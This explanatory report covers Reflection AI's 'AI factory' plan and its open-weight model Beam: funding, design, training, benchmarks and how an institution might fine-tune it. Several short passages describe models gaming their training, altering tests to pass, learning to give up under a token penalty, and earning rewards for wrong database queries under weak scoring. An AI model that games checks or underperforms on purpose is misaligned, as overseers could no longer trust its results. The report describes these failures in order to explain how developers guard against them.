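# Reflection AI's "AI factory" plan for companies and governments

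## What is Reflection AI, and what does it mean by an "AI factory"?

Reflection AI is a New York company that develops open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. It released its first, Beam, in October 2026 as a free download. Reflection wants companies and governments to build their own AI systems, which it calls "AI factories", by combining Beam with their private data and dedicated computing power. The AI factory is still mostly a plan, and Reflection and others do not all describe it the same way.

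### From coding agents to open models

Former Google DeepMind researchers Misha Laskin, now chief executive, and Ioannis Antonoglou, now president and chief technology officer, founded Reflection in March 2024, according to *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026). Before the company released open models, the founders spent their first year in stealth building autonomous coding agents, programs that carry out software tasks with little supervision, according to *Reflection AI forecast*, a profile by the forecasting company FutureSearch.

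Reflection went on to sell Asimov, which Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, presents as an agent for understanding code. An engineer new to a large codebase could ask Asimov questions instead of asking a colleague. Sacra's *Reflection AI*, a business profile, puts the price at $15,000 to $25,000 per user per year, with most customers starting on teams of 5 to 20 engineers, so most first contracts would have cost between $75,000 and $500,000 a year. Asimov ran entirely inside the customer's cloud account, under the customer's access rules. The AI factory would apply the same idea on a much larger scale.

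Reflection AI changed course in 2025. McLaughlin, Palazzolo and Mascarenhas reported in *Reflection AI Targets $1 Billion to Take on Meta, DeepSeek* that the company was seeking more than $1 billion to develop open models that could compete with those of DeepSeek in China, Mistral in France and Meta in the United States. In October 2025 the company announced that it had raised $2 billion at a valuation of $8 billion, with the chipmaker Nvidia among the investors. Laskin pitched it as an "American DeepSeek". TBPN Digest's *Reflection AI raises $2B to build the American DeepSeek* (2025) argued that many businesses cannot use DeepSeek's models because of legal exposure, doubts about where the data came from and compliance rules on Chinese AI. Those businesses would be ready customers for an American model of similar ability.

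Reflection had about 60 staff at the time. eWeek's *Ex-DeepMind Staff Raise $2B to Challenge China's AI Edge* reports that the company expected its revenue to come from large enterprises building products on its models and from governments developing "sovereign AI". Sovereign AI is AI that a country or institution can run under its own control and law. People disagree about how much control the label requires, and whether foreign chips or a foreign model rule it out. Reflection was already planning to sell to enterprises and governments, the customers it now has in mind for the AI factory, a year before it had a model to offer them.

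Investors paid heavily for that plan. FutureSearch traces Reflection's valuation from about $545 million in March 2025, when the company came out of stealth with $130 million raised, to $25 billion in March 2026, when it raised roughly $2.5 billion more. The later figure, which Laskin gave on CNBC that April, is "pre-money", so it excludes the new cash. The valuation rose more than fortyfold in a year, before Reflection had released a model. In January 2026, Antonoglou told an audience in Davos that the company hoped its first model would be "the most powerful open-weight model in the world" (Heath, 2026, *Inside Reflection*). Beam fell short of that in Reflection's own tests, which put it roughly level with GLM-5.2, a model that its Chinese developer, Z.ai, had already replaced with a newer version.

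Whether Reflection will stay independent matters to an institution that plans to build on its models for years. FutureSearch's median forecast for the company's annualized revenue at the end of 2027 is $35 million, with a range of $1 million to $350 million. Reflection's rent for computing power at a single site is about $150 million a month, so even the top of this one forecaster's range would cover less than three months of rent. On October 10, 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was in early talks to invest more in Reflection or buy it, according to Reuters' *Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it* (2026). Nvidia already held an $800 million stake. One option was an "acqui-hire", in which Nvidia would take on Reflection's staff and technology without a lengthy review, according to Constantin's *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake*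 (2026). Turing Post, an AI newsletter, later cautioned that the talks were not a completed deal.

### Closed APIs and open weights

Most customers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't get a copy of the models they pay for. They use a closed API, which lets their software send requests to the model owner's servers and receive responses. The owner runs the machines, sets the price and decides who may connect. For example, Anthropic switched off its strongest models when the Trump administration threatened to bar foreign nationals from using them. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) links this episode to a surge of interest in open models that June.

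With an open-weight model, the institution downloads the parameters, or weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. It loads them onto computers that it owns or rents, so its requests need not go to the model's developer. It also takes on work that the owner of a closed model would have done, such as finding suitable chips, setting up the software that runs the model and fixing whatever breaks.

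"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source", though reporters often use them interchangeably. The Information defines an open-source model as one released with its code and training data, and an open-weight model as one released with only its weights. *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that, in addition to Beam's weights, Reflection released "recipes" (code templates for customizing the model) and tools for measuring how a customization changes the model's abilities and safety guardrails.

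Customizing here mostly means fine-tuning, which is training an existing model further on chosen data or tasks. A bank might fine-tune a model on years of its own credit reports so that the model drafts new ones in the same style. Another technique is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good results. Reflection relied heavily on this technique to make Beam, and an institution can use it too if it has tasks with results it can score. Both techniques change the model's parameters, so an institution that holds them can keep the altered model for itself.

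Much of the commercial case for the AI factory depends on this step. Olson (2026) writes in *A powerful new model from startup Reflection is set to shake up* that a lower-tier open model combined with high-quality company data can in certain situations rival the most expensive frontier systems. Olson doesn't specify those situations or give an example.

Once a model is ready, the recurring expense is inference, which means running the trained model to get answers. Providers price it by the token, a unit of text that is often part of a word. A model with a lower price per token can still cost more to use, as Marshall (2026) shows with two invented models in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*. The first costs $1 per million tokens and uses 30,000 tokens to fix a bug, for a total of 3 cents. The second costs $2 per million tokens but needs only 10,000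 for the same fix, for a total of 2 cents. An institution that runs its own model pays for chips and electricity instead of tokens, but it also saves money with a model that needs fewer tokens, because each task uses the chips for less time. The amount of computation per token depends largely on the model's active parameters, the ones it uses to process that token. Beam uses 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters for each token.

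### Three things with one name

The phrase "AI factory" is older than Reflection's plan. Nvidia uses it for a data center that turns electricity and data into tokens, the output of AI models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promoted the idea for years, and Olson adds that Huang has described combining computing hardware with open models so that businesses keep ownership of their data. That version is already close to Reflection's. Dell also has a product line under the name, and FutureSearch counts a "Dell AI Factory channel" among Reflection's possible sources of revenue.

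Reflection's product, as Olson described it on October 4, 2026, would let an institution set up its own AI system. A company would combine its proprietary data with Reflection's models, secure its own computing power, and end up with a system that is highly customized and cheap. In this sense, the factory is the whole system, and the customer supplies most of the inputs.

Reflection AI defines the term more narrowly on its website. It lists four layers it is building: the open model, an "open core AI stack" of software for customizing the model and running agents, the AI factory, and "AI solutions" on top. The factory layer is "the physical and operational infrastructure" on which the software runs at production scale. This definition excludes the model and the software, which Olson's description includes.

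"AI factory" can also mean a physical data center. Reflection and Shinsegae Group, a South Korean retail conglomerate, have announced plans for a 250-megawatt AI factory in South Korea, which would use Nvidia chips to supply a sovereign AI cloud, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Reflection AI News & Updates*. A data center's size is usually given in megawatts, which measure the electrical power it can draw. A site this large could serve many institutions at once, so it could hold many AI factories in the sense that Olson describes.

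These differences bear on who supplies the computing power. In Olson's account, the customer secures it. Reflection's website counts physical infrastructure as part of the company's own stack, but also says enterprises can run models on their own infrastructure or through Reflection's "ecosystem of partners". In the Korean project, Reflection is helping to plan the data center itself. The company probably intends to offer all of these arrangements, depending on the customer, but it has not set out terms for any of them on that web page. An institution that finds its own chips needs software and advice from Reflection, and bears the loss if the chips stand idle. If Reflection supplies everything in one contract, the arrangement starts to resemble an ordinary cloud service, and the customer's independence depends on what the contract allows.

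### The intended buyers

Reflection's website names developers, enterprises and the public sector as its customers. The free download is enough for developers. The AI factory is for enterprises and the public sector, especially institutions with data they will not send to anyone else. Olson says hedge funds and trading firms are "already eager" to build systems on their closely guarded data, but names none.

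According to the same article, banks and the Pentagon are reluctant to use Chinese models because of the security risks, and almost all of the most powerful open-weight models are Chinese. *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) similarly describes the market as Western companies and governments that can't or don't want to use Chinese models. JPMorgan may already have a financial interest in the outcome, since FutureSearch lists its Security and Resiliency Initiative among the reported participants in the March 2026 funding round.

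Among public agencies, the US Department of Energy has publicly gone the furthest. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the department announced a partnership in May 2026 under which Reflection will provide models at the US national laboratories. The remaining group is allied governments. A Reflection spokesperson told Axios that June that more nations and enterprises were recognizing the risks and costs of depending exclusively on closed models. South Korea is the first test of whether this will lead allied governments to buy from Reflection.

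The size of this market is uncertain. Forlini writes that large enterprises are increasingly moving to open models for control over data security and costs, even though these models often perform worse than proprietary ones. Executives and analysts told Olson that open-weight models still account for a small share of enterprise use, where most of the money is. Both can be true if the market is small but growing, and Reflection's plan depends on that growth continuing.

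### What is on sale

There is no public sign that Reflection has begun selling the AI factory. The undated description on its website has no price or order form and does not mention Beam. On October 16, 2026, the company published Beam's weights and opened a hosted version, free during a public beta. Marshall reported that day that Reflection was still deciding what to charge for the hosted service, and that partners such as Baseten, which runs models for other companies, set their own prices. In November, Reflection published a technical report on Beam and opened Laser, a tool that probes computer systems for security weaknesses, to approved commercial partners. FutureSearch's timeline of the company lists no AI factory launch. Reflection may have sold an AI factory privately, since contracts of this size rarely have a list price, but neither Reflection nor a customer has announced a sale.

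Olson wrote in October that Reflection had "already begun testing this concept" with Shinsegae, but cited only the announcement of a partnership, which does not show that testing had begun. FutureSearch sums up Reflection's deals with institutions, including the Korean one, as "All memoranda, none priced". A memorandum of understanding is a signed statement of intent that usually does not oblige either side to buy or build anything. An institution that wanted such a system in early December 2026 could download Beam the same day, along with the recipes for customizing it. It would then have to find the chips and assemble the rest itself, or open negotiations with Reflection.

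## What does Beam give an institution that wants its own model?

An institution can download Beam, which took up to ten million GPU hours to produce, for free and run it on four to eight current chips. Beam is a capable model for coding and agents, roughly level with GLM-5.2 but well behind today's leading open models. The main reasons to choose it are that it is American and that it needs few tokens to finish a task.

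### The design

Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only some parts of the network. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Abdulhamid, Abuelsorour et al., 2026) describes a network of 52 layers, 49 of which each contain 256 blocks of parameters called experts. In each of those 49 layers, a small component called a router picks 8 experts to process the token.

Based on Beam's published dimensions, each expert has about 39 million parameters, so the 12,544 experts hold about 493 billion of the model's 501 billion parameters. Each token uses eight experts per layer, which total about 15 billion parameters, and the roughly 8 billion parameters outside the experts, for 23 billion active parameters in all. Beam therefore needs about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with 23 billion parameters, but it needs enough memory for all 501 billion because the next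 token may go to any expert.

Beam's context window, the amount of text it can work with at once, is up to one million tokens, or very roughly 750,000 English words. Long inputs take up a lot of GPU memory because the model stores data on every earlier token, known as the KV cache. Reflection reduced this memory use by limiting five of every six layers to the most recent 512 tokens, so that only the sixth uses the whole text. It trained Beam on sequences of up to 512,000 tokens. The one-million figure comes from RULER, a test of retrieval from long texts, on which Beam still performed well beyond its training length. An institution that plans to load very large case files should test Beam on its own documents at lengths above 512,000 tokens.

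### The training

Reflection first trained Beam to predict text, using 23.8 trillion tokens and 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips for about 22 days. Only 13.7 trillion of those tokens were distinct, because Reflection repeated the material it valued most. Code and STEM texts made up 59% of the mixture, English web pages 35%, and web pages in all other languages 5%. The small share of non-English web pages could matter to a buyer in Seoul or Paris, and the only multilingual score in Reflection's capability tables is for programming languages.

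Two shorter stages followed, on 950 billion tokens, to strengthen reasoning and extend the context window. Reflection then ran four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 GPUs. It collected several million tasks with checkable answers and kept nearly one million of the hardest and cleanest. A typical attempt took 12 minutes, and about one in fifty ran for more than an hour. On software and command-line tasks, a program tested the result. A second model then checked passing solutions for signs of cheating, such as altered tests, and the attempt earned no credit if it found any.

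Reflection puts the number of attempts at more than 100 million. That figure is slightly generous because it includes trial runs and a final merging stage. The *Beam Model Technical Report* later gives just over 80 million for the main reinforcement learning jobs. Reinforcement learning took more computing time than the initial training. Multiplying chips by days gives about 3.2 million GPU-hours for the initial training and up to 7 million for reinforcement learning.

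For part of the training run, Reflection trained Beam only on mathematics, science and competitive programming, and its software engineering scores did not fall. Later, Reflection trained it only on software engineering, and its science and coding scores did not fall either. This is encouraging for a bank or ministry that wants to train Beam on one narrow kind of work, although Reflection's run was far larger and more careful than most institutions could manage.

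### Why a penalty on tokens can backfire

During reinforcement learning, Reflection penalized Beam for every token it used. Antonoglou told Marshall that a model under a naive penalty "will just learn to not solve the task", since failing quickly uses fewer tokens than doing the work.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a solved task earns 1 point and the penalty is 0.01 points per 1,000 tokens, so a serious attempt of 30,000 tokens loses 0.30. Early in training, the model might succeed one time in ten. A serious attempt then earns 0.10 on average, for a net loss of 0.20, while a one-line reply loses almost nothing, so training will push the model toward one-line replies. If the model succeeds six times in ten, the same attempt nets 0.30 on average, and training rewards the effort.

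Beam's training carried this risk because failed attempts also incurred the length penalty. Antonoglou's answer was that with enough reinforcement learning, the model learns to both solve the task and be brief. Reflection also dropped the tasks that the model nearly always failed, which probably helped because giving up is the best strategy on those tasks.

Reflection also gave Beam an effort setting that users can raise for hard problems. The setting fixes a token budget. During training, an attempt that ran out of budget earned no credit for correctness, and the shorter of two correct solutions scored higher. After reinforcement learning, Beam achieved similar scores with fewer tokens than before, and higher scores at similar length.

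When Marshall asked what Beam had sacrificed for brevity, Antonoglou replied, "You don't give up anything." That holds when Beam is compared with an earlier version of itself, but it doesn't mean that short answers are as good as long ones. On DeepSWE, a test built from original software engineering tasks, Beam's score rises with the effort setting, and Reflection ran its published comparisons at 512, the highest setting it charted. An institution that lowers the setting to save tokens can expect lower scores than the published ones.

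### The release

On October 16, 2026, Reflection published the following:

- **The weights, at three levels of precision.** The 16-bit version is the reference copy and the natural starting point for further training. The 8-bit and 4-bit versions store most parameters more coarsely, so they need less memory and run faster.
- **A drafter model** of 1.9 billion parameters. It guesses the next several tokens, and Beam checks the guesses in a single pass and keeps the ones that fit. The output is statistically the same as Beam's alone, and in Reflection's tests it arrived 1.9 to 3 times as fast.
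- **The fine-tuning recipes and evaluation tools** that Deutscher reported. The tools include a set of safety tests.
- **Mirror CLI**, a command-line harness. A harness is the software around a model that carries out its tool calls, such as opening a file or running a program, and feeds back the results. Without one, Beam can only produce text.

Reflection trained the drafter on Beam's own output, so if an institution fine-tunes Beam heavily, the drafter will probably guess correctly less often. This would slow the model down without making its answers worse. Training the drafter took Reflection about 3,400 GPU-hours, equal to two and a half weeks on eight GPUs. A fine-tuned 16-bit model also needs a new conversion to 4 bits. Reflection's calibration for that step took six hours on a single eight-GPU server.

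Reflection did not release the training data, and the technical report's list of released items does not include the nearly one million practice tasks. Some of this material came from vendors or under licence, so Reflection may have had no right to publish it. Other developers have released more. NVIDIA, for example, describes its Nemotron models as a family with open weights, training data and recipes.

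Laskin has argued that "the only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2*). But an institution that has Beam's weights still cannot find out what data Beam was trained on. A regulator or court that wanted to know whether the data included a particular person's records or a particular publisher's books would have to ask Reflection.

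### How much memory it needs

The weights alone set a minimum. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, 501 billion parameters take about 1,002 gigabytes. Halving the precision halves the total. The actual files follow the sum closely except at 4 bits:

| Version | Weights by simple arithmetic | Actual files | B300 chips for the full context window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (BF16) | 1,002 GB | 1,003 GB | 8 |
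| 8-bit (FP8) | 501 GB | 503 GB | 4 |
| 4-bit (NVFP4) | at least 250 GB | about 294 GB | 4 |

The 4-bit files are larger than the minimum for two reasons. Reflection compressed only the experts and left the other 8 billion parameters at higher precision, which adds about 12 GB. Each group of 16 compressed values also has a scaling factor, and those factors add about 31 GB.

A B300, the Nvidia chip that Reflection used for these tests, has 288 GB of memory, so a server with eight of them has about 2,300 GB, enough for any version of Beam. In theory, the 16-bit version also fits on four chips, but it leaves room for only about 213,000 tokens of notes, a fifth of the full context window. Many institutions own older machines. A server with eight of Nvidia's 80 GB H100 chips has 640 GB, which is enough for the 8-bit version with a modest margin but far too little for the 16-bit version.

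The chips' memory must hold working data for every open conversation as well as the model's weights. On four B300s, the 8-bit version leaves room for 5.8 million tokens across all users and the 4-bit version for 8.2 million, or about eight conversations at maximum length. Most conversations are far shorter. Reflection replayed recorded coding sessions with 80,000 to 100,000 tokens of input per request, and four B300s running the 4-bit version served 64 sessions at once at about 51 tokens per second each, faster than most people read. These sessions reused about 95% of their input from one request to the next, which reduced the computation considerably, so an office where everyone submits new documents would get less performance from the same chips.

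In Reflection's tests across 22 benchmarks, the 8-bit version matched the original on average, and the 4-bit version scored just under half a point lower. A compressed version is therefore the sensible choice for most institutions.

### The scores

Constantin noted on October 5 that Reflection was aiming Beam at GLM-5.2. Against that model it does well. Against newer ones it does not, as these results from the *Beam Model Technical Report* show:

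| Test | Beam | Inkling | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 23B | 41B | 40B | 40B | 104B | 16B |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 80.1 | 63.8 | 81.0 | 88.2 | 88.3 | 90.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 81.6 | 77.6 | – | – | – | – |
| DeepSWE 1.1 (original engineering tasks) | 43.3 | – | 44.0 | 61.0 | 68.0 | 74.2 |
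| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 39.3 | – | 26.2 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 54.8 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 78.2 | 77.3 | 78.3 | 79.7 | 88.7 | 84.0 |

Inkling comes from an American developer, Thinking Machines Lab, and the other four rivals are Chinese. Beam fails about one task in five on Terminal-Bench and Kimi K3 fails about one in eight, but the gap between them is much wider on DeepSWE.

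Beam's best-looking result, on SWE-bench Verified, has the weakest comparison because the technical report's table gives scores on that test for only two rivals, Inkling and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, both American. Reflection reported Beam's score as 80.9 in October and 81.6 in November. The difference is probably noise, since Reflection warns that scores can move by a point or two between runs. The one-point gap between Beam and GLM-5.2 on Terminal-Bench is probably noise too.

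Two benchmarks in the table matter more to an ordinary company than the coding tests. AutomationBench tests models on business workflows that span several applications. Beam easily beats GLM-5.2 on it but completes only about four tasks in ten. The other benchmark simulates a bank's customer-support desk. Beam scores 36.1, close to GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 (37.1 each) but far below Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max (55.2). Beam is not reliable enough to do such work unsupervised, at least before an institution customizes it.

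The technical report also lists a score of 31.8 for Beam on a test of answering questions about a codebase, compared with 61.0 for GLM-5.3 and 68.0 for Kimi K3. The GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scores are identical to those models' DeepSWE scores, so one pair may be a copying error.

### The efficiency claim

Reflection says that Beam needs three to four times less inference compute than GLM-5.2. The technical report gives the same figure but compares Beam more loosely with "many models of its class". According to Marshall, Reflection estimates compute per token from the number of active parameters. GLM-5.2 has 40 billion and Beam has 23.4 billion, so by this estimate Beam uses about 1.7 times less compute per token. The remaining factor of roughly 1.8 to 2.3 has to come from Beam finishing the same work in about half as many tokens.

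This is a reasonable first estimate, but it ignores the work of looking back over earlier text, which grows with the length of the conversation. Counting only the tokens a model writes also leaves out those it reads, and agents read a lot. In Reflection's own reinforcement learning, new input exceeded output for much of the run, even though the system reused more than 94% of earlier input. The amount of arithmetic also doesn't translate directly into cost. When a large mixture-of-experts model writes, its speed depends mainly on how fast the chips can fetch parameters from memory. The buyer pays for the chips even though most of their computing capacity sits idle during this time.

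Marshall observed that Reflection's chart of scores against tokens written leaves out DeepSeek. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has only 16 billion active parameters, about a third fewer than Beam, and outscores it on eight of the ten tests for which the technical report gives both results. Beam would have to write far fewer tokens than DeepSeek to be cheaper per task. Antonoglou told Marshall that Beam compares favorably, and cited the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which said that on early evidence few open models of similar ability used as few tokens. This independently supports the claim that Beam uses few tokens, but it doesn't compare Beam with DeepSeek. An institution that cannot use Chinese models doesn't need that comparison, and Beam's advantage over Inkling, which has 41 billion active parameters and scores lower on most tests, is easier to accept.

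### Where Beam stands in December 2026

Beam has done worse in independent testing than in Reflection's own. FutureSearch reports that Beam scored 18 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many benchmarks, and ranked 11th of the 12 open-weight models listed. The leader, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored 46. FutureSearch also writes that Beam started 16 points behind the leader, which would put it at 30. The two scores can't both be right on the same scale, but they may come from different versions of the index. Beam is far behind the leader on either score.

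Beam's position among American models is stronger but contested. Meta released Muse Spark Open the day before Beam's weights came out and calls it the most capable American open-weight model. It has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, so by Reflection's method each of its tokens takes about 1.8 times as much compute as one of Beam's. Meta has not published how many tokens its model uses per task, so the total compute per task is unknown. Thinking Machines Lab followed on November 20 with Inkling 2 Mini. The software developer Simon Willison says it runs its middle layers three times for each token to reach the right answer in fewer tokens. Reflection is therefore no longer alone in promoting a model for needing fewer tokens.

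Z.ai also has a newer model, GLM-5.4. Willison could access it only through a paid coding subscription, and Z.ai says it will release the weights after further safety work. Until then, GLM-5.3 is the version an institution could compare with Beam on its own machines.

Reflection's tables include no closed models. The company concedes that Kimi K3 and other leading open models are ahead of Beam on raw capability. It says its next releases are meant to bring open models closer to the frontier, so it evidently considers the best closed systems further ahead still. It is already training a larger successor to Beam. FutureSearch gives a 5% chance that any Reflection model will lead the open-weight ranking before 2028.

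## How would an institution build a system from Beam and its own data?

An institution would pick one narrow task, build a private test for it, and then try increasingly expensive ways of adapting Beam until a version passes. Much of the effort goes into the data and the test. In 2026, companies tuned other open models this way, and the results beat leading closed models on some narrow tasks. On broader professional work the advantage was small, and some newer open models matched a tuned model without tuning.

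Laskin gave two reasons for a company to customize an open model, according to TBPN Digest (2025): a closed model does the job well but costs too much, or the company's data is unlike anything the closed model was trained on. A hypothetical insurer with both problems receives 2,000 claim files a day and wants software to send each one to the payments desk, a loss adjuster or the fraud team. The insurer won't send the files to a closed API because they contain medical records.

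Marshall reports that Beam's weights are under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets the insurer modify them, use them commercially and keep its changes private. Reflection intends to do some of this work for its customers. In a job advertisement that Jobverse reposted, the company sought engineers to clean customers' data, build test sets and fine-tune its models.

### The task and the test

The insurer should choose a task that its staff do often and where experienced people agree on the answers. It then sets aside perhaps 1,000 recent claims as a private test and keeps them out of all training. Two senior claims handlers sort each claim independently. If they agree on only 92% of the claims, a model that scores 90% is close to the best result this test can measure.

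For a model that sorts 85% of files correctly, a test on 1,000 files has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points either way, and a test on 100 files has one of about 7. Tuning typically adds 5 to 10 points, so the smaller test could easily miss the gain.

The insurer also needs to set a pass mark before it sees any scores. The hedge fund Bridgewater Associates tuned a model to sort financial documents, and its investors wanted at least 80% accuracy before they would trust a system in daily work, according to Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*.

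A test can contain errors. In *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found errors in 52.8% of the items in a public test of how well models turn business questions into database queries. An institution that doesn't check its tests for errors may reject a good model or deploy a bad one.

### Cleaning and clearing the data

Clearing data means checking that the institution is allowed to use it for this purpose. Privacy law or a client contract may allow the insurer to read a medical report to settle a claim but not to train a model on it. The insurer would remove names and policy numbers from the training files where it can, because a trained model may later reproduce text from them.

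Cleaning the data is harder than it looks because the insurer's records show where each old file went, which is not always where it should have gone. Bridgewater had a similar problem with labels it bought from vendors whose annotators were not finance experts. Many of the labels turned out to be wrong, and models trained on them performed poorly.

To solve this, Bridgewater trained a model on the cheap labels and then ran it on the same documents. Where the model's answer differed from the label, either the label was wrong or the document was difficult, so an expert reviewed it. If the insurer had 10,000 labeled claims and the model's answers differed on 1,500 of them, experts taking three minutes per file would need 75 hours instead of 500. However, this method misses mistakes that the annotators made consistently, because the model learns to make them too.

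An institution still needs experts if it uses another AI model as the checker. Zhu and colleagues audited 2,500 training examples and found that more than half of the supposedly correct queries contained errors. OpenAI's o3 was usually right when it flagged a mistake, but it caught only 24.5% of the errors that human reviewers found.

### Prompts and retrieval

The insurer should try the unmodified model with written instructions before training anything. Sequoia Capital's *When (and How) to Post-Train Your Own AI Models* recommends starting with prompting, then retrieval, then fine-tuning, because a team can test a new prompt in minutes.

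Good instructions can make a model much more accurate. Closed models averaged about 50% accuracy on Bridgewater's six tasks when the prompt only stated the task, and reached the mid-70s after the fund's experts wrote detailed instructions. One useful change was to replace the two labels "relevant" and "irrelevant" with three, so that a model could mark an article on a small share offering as relevant but uninteresting.

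Instructions cannot hold every customer's policy, so the next step is retrieval. The insurer splits its documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a claim arrives, the software finds the passages closest in meaning to it, such as the flood exclusion in that customer's policy, and adds them to the request. Beam's parameters stay the same. If the policy changes, the insurer replaces the document and the next request uses the new version.

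A model can ignore the information it retrieves. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, the supplied notes defined "sodium-free" as zero sodium, but the model searched for foods with sodium below 5. Ignoring supplied information accounted for 24.2% of failures in their pilot analysis. Beam might similarly apply a typical deductible to a claim even when given the customer's actual policy.

| | Retrieval | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
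|---|---|---|---|
| What the institution supplies | Searchable documents | Example inputs with good answers | Tasks and a way to score results |
| What changes | The request | The model's parameters | The model's parameters |
| Where it is worth the cost | Facts that change or need a citation | Formats, styles and decisions that experts can demonstrate | Work with checkable results but few worked examples |
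| Main expense | Longer input on every request | Expert time | Computing time and a reliable scoring method |

### Fine-tuning on examples

If retrieval isn't enough, the insurer can train Beam on examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs an input with a good answer, and training adjusts the parameters to make that answer more likely. The insurer might use several thousand past claims, each with the correct destination and a short explanation by a senior handler. This method suits judgments that experts make reliably but struggle to put into a prompt. However, the model also learns the mistakes in the examples, and it is unlikely to become much better than the people who wrote them.

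Changing all of Beam's parameters would be expensive because it requires so much memory. A common training setup needs about 16 bytes for every parameter it changes, because it also stores the direction of each adjustment and running averages of past adjustments. For 501 billion parameters, that is about 8,000 GB, or the memory of 28 B300 chips, not counting the documents.

A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, avoids most of this. The institution freezes the model and trains a small set of additional parameters, as SiliconANGLE (2025) explains. Much of a language model consists of matrices, which are large grids of numbers. Suppose one of them, W, has 7,168 rows and 7,168 columns, for about 51.4 million numbers. Instead of changing W, training creates two thin matrices:

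- **B**, with 7,168 rows and 16 columns
- **A**, with 16 rows and 7,168 columns

Multiplying B by A gives a grid the same size as W, so the tuned model can use W + BA in place of W. The two thin matrices hold 2 × 7,168 × 16 = 229,376 numbers, about 0.45% as many as W. The rank, 16, limits the adapter to changing W in 16 independent directions, which is often enough for a narrow task.

These dimensions are illustrative. Each of Beam's experts has about 39 million parameters in total, so its matrices are smaller than W, and a rank of 16 would train a larger share of them. The frozen weights must still stay in memory, but the whole job may fit on one server with eight B300s.

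The insurer could keep one copy of Beam and switch between small LoRA adapters for claims, underwriting and complaints. SiliconANGLE notes that LoRA often gives lower quality than full fine-tuning, although Thinking Machines, the developer of Inkling, has described a version that it says comes close. Bridgewater's results probably came from an adapter, because it trained its model on Tinker, Thinking Machines' customization service, which uses LoRA.

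### Rewarding attempts that can be checked

Senior claims handlers can easily mark where each of 5,000 claims should go, but few have time to write out their reasoning for each one. Reinforcement learning needs only their answers. The model works through each claim in its own way, and a program checks its final answer against the handler's.

LMSYS (2026) describes the process as a loop in its training software, Miles. After each round of attempts, the trainer updates the weights and sends them back to the machines making the attempts.

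In the method Bridgewater used, the model tries each task several times, and training compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Suppose Beam tries one claim eight times and gets it right twice. With 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25. Training makes the two correct attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75 each, and the six wrong ones less likely, with a weight of 0.25 each. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that claim. The insurer therefore needs claims that Beam gets right only some of the time. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* cites better base models and mature tools as reasons reinforcement learning now works.

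Generating the attempts takes the most computing. One pass over 5,000 claims with eight attempts each requires generating 40,000 answers, while supervised fine-tuning requires generating none. Fireworks AI's *Own your intelligence* says that producing attempts often takes much of the total time, and that chips can sit idle while a few long attempts finish. However, the training may not need much data. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models* (2026) advertises training from a small set of prompts. AWS and Fireworks both sell these services.

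A weak scoring program can reward wrong answers and leave the model less accurate. Zhu and colleagues first rewarded any database query that returned the right answer. One query averaged the prices of individual items instead of order totals, but it earned the reward because every order in the test database contained a single item. In a pilot run, 32.8% of the rewards went to queries that were not fully equivalent to the correct one. The researchers added a program that checks whether two queries would return the same answer on other databases, and they penalized the model for ignoring supplied information. Accuracy rose from 88.55% with clean data alone to 91.37% with the improved rewards.

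If a handler did not move a file, that would be a similarly weak signal for the insurer, since a busy handler may leave a misdirected file where it is.

### Deployment and the next base model

After each round of training, the insurer runs the private test again, along with tests of abilities it wants to keep. The evaluation tools released with Beam can help show whether tuning has damaged other skills or safeguards. The system could then sort live claims for a month without acting on them while staff work as usual. If the results are still good, the insurer can let the system route the files and have staff check a sample.

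The retrieval software should enforce access rules, so that Beam receives only documents the user is allowed to see. Information learned in training is harder to control because no filter can reliably separate it from the rest of the model, so an adapter trained on fraud investigations should be available only to the fraud team. The insurer can delete a customer's file from the document store at once, but it would probably have to train a new adapter to remove the file's influence on an existing one.

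Reflection is already training Beam's successor. The insurer's adapter will not transfer to it because the adapter consists of corrections to Beam's numbers, but the insurer can reuse the private test, the cleaned labels and the scoring program. It should first run the new model on the private test without any tuning, since the model may pass.

### Can a tuned open model rival the best closed ones?

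Three company studies from 2026, all from before Beam's release, help test Olson's claim that good company data can sometimes let a weaker open model match the best closed ones.

Bridgewater is the clearest case in favor of this approach. The fund started with Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba that scored 44.8% on the six sorting tasks. Reinforcement learning raised its average to 84.7%. The best closed model with the best prompts averaged 78.2%, so the trained model made about 30% fewer mistakes. Inference cost 13.8 times less per task, not counting the experts' time or the training.

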